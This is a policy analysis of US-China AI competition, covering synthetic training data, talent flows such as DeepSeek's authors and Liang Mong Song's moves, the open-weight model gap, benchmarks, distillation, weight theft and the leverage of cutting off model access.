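In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when human text is scarce. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, using 5 billion tokens of web text. They trained some models on the same text repeatedly, and others also on versions of it that a second model had rewritten as tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists or mathematical explanations. The rewriting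 model was the same size and was trained on the same 5 billion tokens, plus brief training in rewriting based on 1,000 documents.

Models trained only on repeated passes over the original text began to get worse at predicting new text after about three passes. At every model size, the best mixture of original and rewritten text beat the best result from repetition alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% to 71% as the computing budget grew from enough for three passes to enough for 24. Rewriting helped less with question answering, where training on the original text alone was better up to six passes. It also helped less when the original collection was of higher quality.

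Roberts and colleagues also calculated the cost. If a model has N parameters and reads D tokens, of which a fraction R are rewrites by a model with M parameters, the number of operations is roughly

6 × N × D + 4 × M × R × D

The first term is the compute used for training and the second is the compute used for rewriting. If the rewriter is as large as the model being trained and rewrites make up 71% of the training text, rewriting adds 47% to the training compute. But earlier research found little benefit from rewriters larger than about 3 billion parameters. Using one of that size to rewrite all the text for a model 100 times larger would add less than 1%, so a country short of chips could still do it.

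In a second experiment, with plenty of human text available, a new model whose training text was 32% rewrites did better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, though it was slightly worse on average. Training it took about a tenth of the computing power used to train the rewriter.

*It's All Training* (2026) trained small models only on synthetic text, almost 80 billion tokens based on some 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational documents from the web. It lagged on tests of broad general knowledge, because a model can't learn facts that its source articles leave out.

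A model trained on synthetic text from earlier models may also lose unusual facts and styles, because each round tends to favour common patterns over rare ones, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains. Keeping human text in the training mixture should limit this loss.

All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, and the leading developers keep their synthetic datasets private. But both Chinese and American companies use rephrased text in major models, so neither country seems to have a monopoly on the method.

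### Why data is mostly an advantage between firms

A US ban on American publishers licensing their archives to Chinese developers would have little effect on companies that already have most of the public web and can rewrite it. China also has plenty of experts to write examples and engineers to build training environments. A company that has already built good environments may gain months on its competitors, which is valuable in a fast-moving industry but gives a government little leverage.

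User records are harder to replace, because a company gets them only by having users. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) point out in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that Google and Meta have much larger and more varied global user bases than their Chinese competitors. But a Chinese company can collect records from hundreds of millions of people at home. Those records are enough to improve a product, though the company may learn less from them about customers in Brazil.

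The best candidate for a data chokepoint between states is probably data from running a machine nobody else has, such as ASML's records from decades of chip production. No website contains these records, and a rival can't collect similar ones until its own machines are running in factories. The machine is therefore the underlying chokepoint, and the data makes that chokepoint last longer.

### How people carry know-how

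A researcher can work for only one laboratory at a time, so when one laboratory hires a researcher, another loses that person. Know-how is more like data, because a researcher who leaves takes a copy and the colleagues who stay keep theirs. Hiring can therefore weaken chokepoints in other technologies, as when Samuel Slater rebuilt spinning machines from memory or former ASML staff helped build China's EUV prototype.

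Companies have trouble preventing this. ASML limits which employees can work on EUV, but the AI Futures Project notes that privacy laws make it hard for the company to keep track of people after they leave. Their contracts are also hard to enforce once they are in China.

### Where leading AI researchers train and work

The best-known counts of AI talent cover researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. Sheehan and Zhuang give the results for 2019 and 2022, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports The Economist's figures for 2025.

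| Share of leading researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began their careers in China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Worked in China | 11% | 28% | About 37% |
| Worked in the United States | 59% | 42% | Not given |

Most of the change since 2022 is in where Chinese graduates work. In 2019, 37% of the researchers with a first degree from China were at Chinese institutions. By 2025, nearly 70% had stayed in the country.

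The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports a similar pattern at another leading conference, where the United States accounted for about 32% of the papers and mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half. Comparisons between years are uncertain because analysts assign researchers to countries in different ways. AI World, for instance, changed its method between NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026. Conference papers also exclude work that companies keep secret, which probably includes much of the most valuable research.

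China's share has grown without large numbers of Chinese researchers leaving the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had come from China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States, 10 were working for Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone elsewhere. The 87 stayed despite visa delays, a pandemic that cut most flights between the two countries, and prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed.

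A few returnees can still have a large effect. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the world's best open-weight models. More recently, the Chinese company Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

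### The team behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a useful test of whether China still needs people trained abroad. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, 2025) examined the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five major papers. Their 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, covers seven papers and 356 researchers. They could trace the careers of 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions.

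Foreign experience was more common among DeepSeek's core researchers than across the whole team. Only 10 of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had experience only in China. The 80 authors with some American experience were also the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each. DeepSeek could probably have built a large research team without them, but perhaps not such a strong one.

The update also found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This can be true even though Sheehan and Zhuang found that most Chinese researchers stay in America, because the two studies sampled different people. Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers who were in the United States, while Johnston and Zegart sampled people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, which leaves out almost everyone who went to America and stayed. Johnston and Zegart's figure reflects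 how DeepSeek recruited and can't be used to measure how well the United States keeps the people it trains.

### Liang Mong Song's moves to Samsung and SMIC

The semiconductor engineer Liang Mong Song has worked for three of the world's main chipmakers. He spent nearly 20 years at TSMC in Taiwan and helped develop its version of the FinFET, a type of transistor that stands up from the surface of the chip. According to AppleInsider, he left in 2009 after the company passed him over for a promotion to head all its research and development.

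Liang joined Samsung in July 2011. PhoneArena's *Court rules that Samsung stole trade secrets from TSMC* reports that Taiwan's CommonWealth magazine considered him a big reason Samsung beat TSMC to the next generation of chips, which Samsung calls 14 nm and TSMC calls 16 nm. TSMC sued Liang, and the evidence in court included signs that the two companies' chips had become extremely alike as they moved from 65 nm to 14 and 16 nm.

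In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court ruled for TSMC and barred Liang from disclosing the company's secrets or information about its research staff, and from working for Samsung until the end of that year, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). The work ban lasted only a few months and began four years after he had joined Samsung, which was already making the new chips.

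Liang later became co-chief executive of SMIC. According to the AI Futures Project, he and the engineers he brought with him turned the company into a global player.

The ruling is good evidence that Liang passed on secrets, but it doesn't show how much time they saved. Samsung had been making advanced chips for years and spent heavily on research, so it might have reached 14 nm soon anyway. Some similarities may have arisen because the companies bought the same machines, and the earliest processes in the comparison predate Liang's arrival. When he worked at SMIC, the company had state support and could still buy ASML's immersion machines. His career suggests that a senior engineer can greatly speed up a company that already has good equipment and many engineers, but nobody has shown that a senior engineer could do the same for a company that lacks them.

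### Attempts to keep engineers from helping a rival

In October 2022 the United States began requiring its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping factories in China make advanced chips. The rule applies wherever they live, so it covered Americans already working for Chinese companies. But it doesn't stop engineers of other nationalities, and an American can escape it by giving up citizenship.

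Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market more than tripled in the three years after they lost American staff, so the loss clearly didn't stop them, though it may have slowed them. The controls on foreign machines brought them many new customers in the same period, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the rule on American staff.

Taiwan bars Chinese companies from recruiting there without permission and has increased the penalties for stealing secrets. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC employee, to ten years in prison under the National Security Act. *Taiwan Court Sentences Ex-Tokyo Electron Engineer to 10 Years* reports that three other former TSMC workers got two to six years and the court fined the Taiwanese subsidiary of the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron NT$150 million. According to Tom's Hardware, the theft was presumably meant to help Tokyo Electron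 sell equipment to TSMC.

Liang's punishment was to leave his job for a few months, so the new penalties should be a much stronger deterrent. They work best against people who copy files or photograph documents, as one of Chen's alleged accomplices did in a separate case. It is much harder to prove that an engineer used remembered or tacit knowledge from an old job, because there is no copied file to find.

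China has gone further by limiting foreign travel. It has long restricted academics and managers of state companies, and in 2026 it extended the practice to private AI firms. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that some staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. By September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval too, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, citing Bloomberg, adds that the rule is not a complete ban and that it is unclear how many families it covers.

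Under border rules that also took effect that month, China can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken its technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, had alarmed the government, which blocked the deal in April.

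There is no good evidence yet of how these limits affect departures. They can stop a particular person at the airport, but Bloomberg's September report, as summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, suggests that the limits may also push ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers, before the government considers them important. The limits could also discourage people like Yang Zhilin from coming home, since they may not be able to leave again. In Clayton and colleagues' model, buyers avoid a supplier because they expect coercion later, and researchers may avoid a country for the same reason.

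### How data and talent score on the six factors

| Factor | Data | Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Capital intensity | Mostly low | Low to hire a few people, high to educate thousands |
| Learning-curve depth | Low, except for factory records | High |
| Independent suppliers | Many | Many, including China's own universities |
| System integration | Low | Medium, because experts work in teams |
| Complements protecting the leader | Weak, except for user records | Strong, especially chips and colleagues |
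| Rival's resources | Large | Large |

Data would be a weak chokepoint on almost every factor. Talent looks stronger because experience takes years to build and researchers need chips and good colleagues to be productive. The American lead in chips may therefore do more to keep researchers in the United States than any rule about where they can work. But China now educates half of the leading researchers, so if no more researchers returned from America, it would miss out on some excellent people but continue to make progress.

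The United States also can't easily threaten such a halt, because it can't order researchers to stay if they want to go home, the way it can refuse to sell chips. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia, in the article that KrASIA republished, that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research. If the United States expelled them for fear of leaks, many would probably work for its rival.

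## Observed evidence on model weights

Researchers who change laboratories take their know-how with them but have to leave the trained models behind. A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run it.

Weights are very expensive to make, because training ties up so many chips, but almost free to copy. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a one-terabyte drive, and a gigabit connection would transfer it in a little over two hours. The copy works as well as the original, so whoever gets it skips the years of trial production that held back China's makers of jet engines and lithography machines. But like a sample chip, the file reveals little about how its developer made it, so it is of limited help in making the next model.

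A developer can sell the use of a model without releasing its weights by keeping them on servers it controls and charging customers to send requests. It can then deny access to anyone it chooses. The threat of denying access is less effective when someone publishes comparable weights, trains a similar model on the hosted model's answers, or steals the weights.

### How far the open models trail

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove the safeguards (UK AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). The best open-weight models are Chinese, so American companies can't prevent open releases from eroding the chokepoint just by keeping their own weights closed. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes open release as China's chosen strategy,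 in which wide use leads to improvements and then to wider use. By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen.

The usual measure of the gap is the number of days between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the first closed model that scored as well. Using this method, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

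Other testers mostly find larger gaps. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it judged the Chinese model about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI (2026) found an average gap of four months since the start of the year. Its page on *Open-weight models* lists several other estimates.

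| Tester and date | What it tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
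| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

### Why the choice of benchmark matters

On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, which it had committed to in advance, V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

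CAISI combines such results with a formula from school testing. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then rates each model's ability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Tests that nearly every model passes, such as CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, can't show a difference this large because scores are already near the maximum.

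*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by 8–10 months on private tests but only 4–6 months on public ones. The difference was even clearer when the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the old index gave Kimi 55 points and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, 58. Four days later the new index, 60% of which came from private tests or tests with hidden answers, gave them 46 and 58.

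Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, or tuned their models for well-known tests. But Artificial Analysis also added new coding and science tasks in the same revision, and CAISI's private tests are among its hardest, so keeping the questions private may not fully explain the wider gap.

How far China's models trail America's also depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten the best public American models at designing web pages and other parts of software that users see. A week later, the British and American institutes' *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3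 never gained the ability to run any code it chose on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

A gap measured in months also depends on how fast the leading models were improving. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model when GLM-5.2 came out was already nine index points ahead of it. A small gap on tests also does not guarantee a useful model. The study of 17 benchmarks found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth.

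I put more weight on the private tests, which suggest a gap of roughly six to ten months for difficult work. The gap is probably shorter for many everyday tasks.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to imitate the rest. This is far cheaper than paying experts to write examples. By Willison's figures, a million tokens of output from Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $20, so a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $100,000. The developer can train directly on the answers it buys, whereas a chemist couldn't learn to make one of Teece's catalysts by analysing a purchased sample.

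On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. In November a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data for Chinese models.

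Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

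Epoch AI's estimates of training compute suggest that ordinary progress in algorithms does not fully explain how Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing power as OpenAI. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would account for a factor of only about 2.3 of that elevenfold difference. Distillation could explain much of the rest, but so could unusually good engineering or training aimed at the tested skills. The comparison is also uncertain because Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

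According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusations of distillation. The results fit because the public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous hacking requests, so a developer copying their answers would collect few good examples. But a laboratory short of chips and focused on ordinary coding would show the same weakness. Distillation probably helped Chinese developers, though the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause.

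If Chinese developers narrowed the gap by training on the outputs of American models, they would have trouble overtaking the Americans that way, because they need a stronger model to copy. American companies would also have trouble stopping them without turning away paying customers. They can close suspicious accounts, but a determined buyer can open new ones or go through a reseller.

### Theft

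A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, including abilities its owner has not offered to any customer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security against such theft, from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to stop the most capable states. RAND judged that no company could reach the highest level at the time, and that doing so would take years of work and help from government security agencies.

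RAND recommends keeping few copies of the weights and limiting who can access them. This is hard for a company with a popular product, because serving customers around the world means running copies in many data centres.

The gap between open and closed models limits what a thief gains. If a free model will match the stolen one in six months, the thief gains about six months. Stealing an unreleased model could gain much more. The owner might not discover the theft for some time, and could keep making threats that no longer work on the country that has the weights.

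### What a customer loses in a cut-off

Chinese chipmakers could keep using ASML's machines for a while without ASML's help, whereas a company that loses hosted access to a model loses the model immediately. But the company can also replace the model quickly. Sim and colleagues point out that services such as OpenRouter make it easy to switch between models. They consider Singapore extremely exposed in training leading models but only moderately exposed in using them. Akimitsu found that no single company dominates model use.

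In Clayton and colleagues' terms, the best open model is the customer's fallback. A company that lost access to GPT-5.5 in May 2026 could have switched to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Switching might also have saved money. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. But the saving depends on the comparison. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost anywhere from 53% less to 41% more than a small OpenAI model of similar ability.

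Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would nearly fill the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. A university could rent those, but a service with millions of users needs many such sets, so a chip shortage limits wide use of copied weights far more than use by a small group. The need for expensive chips also fades over time for any given level of ability. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier.

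The leaders' continued progress does more to protect them. By Raschka's measure, the open model Llama 3.1 405B trailed the leaders by 71 days at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 by 95 days in 2026. The followers have matched the leaders' pace without passing them. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, because closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories might pull further ahead by training directly on users' feedback.

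Laboratories can also keep their best models to themselves, which stops outsiders from distilling them. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. Gaps between release dates don't measure this part of the lead. But a laboratory can't threaten to cut customers off from a model it has never sold them. It can still use the model to speed up its own research, or offer a government early access in return for something.

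### How weights score on the six factors

Training a leading model and running a copied one face such different obstacles that a single score would mislead:

| Factor | Training a leading model | Running copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capital intensity | High | Low for a small group, high for a whole country |
| Learning-curve depth | Medium, because know-how spreads quickly | Low |
| Independent suppliers | Several, all some months behind | Anyone who has the file |
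| System integration | High, with thousands of chips working together | Low to medium |
| Complements protecting the leader | Chips and user feedback | Mainly chips |
| Rival's resources | Large | Large |

The first column looks like a moderately strong chokepoint and the second like a very weak one. A supplier's leverage over buyers depends mostly on the second column, because a buyer who can run someone else's model doesn't need to train one.

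### What a lead of some months can buy

If open models stay six months behind hosted ones, a customer without hosted access stays six months behind for as long as the ban lasts. A ministry that uses AI to translate documents would concede very little to avoid that delay, because it hardly affects its work, while a company competing to automate research might concede a great deal.

A short lead probably matters most in computer security. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Epoch AI showed how dangerous delay could be in October 2026, when its researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A bank or government that gets a better model first can find and repair its own security flaws before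 an open model helps criminals find them. It might accept demanding terms for that access, but only if it gets the model quickly.

Offering access to a closed model suits bargains that both sides can complete within months, such as early access in return for sharing information about attacks. It is a poor basis for asking a government to change its policy for ten years, because the government could take the model now and switch to an open one later. The United States has even less to threaten China with, because China already makes the main substitutes.

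The House committee worries that China could gain leverage over the United States, and compares American companies' growing use of Chinese open models to their earlier purchases of Huawei and ZTE equipment. Beijing can't withdraw weights that Americans have already downloaded, so it would have much less power over these users than over customers of a Chinese hosted service. It could tell Chinese laboratories to stop publishing new models. Users would still have the old models, but at the present pace of progress these would be far behind within a year or two, and the United States would need a competitive open model of its own to replace them cheaply.
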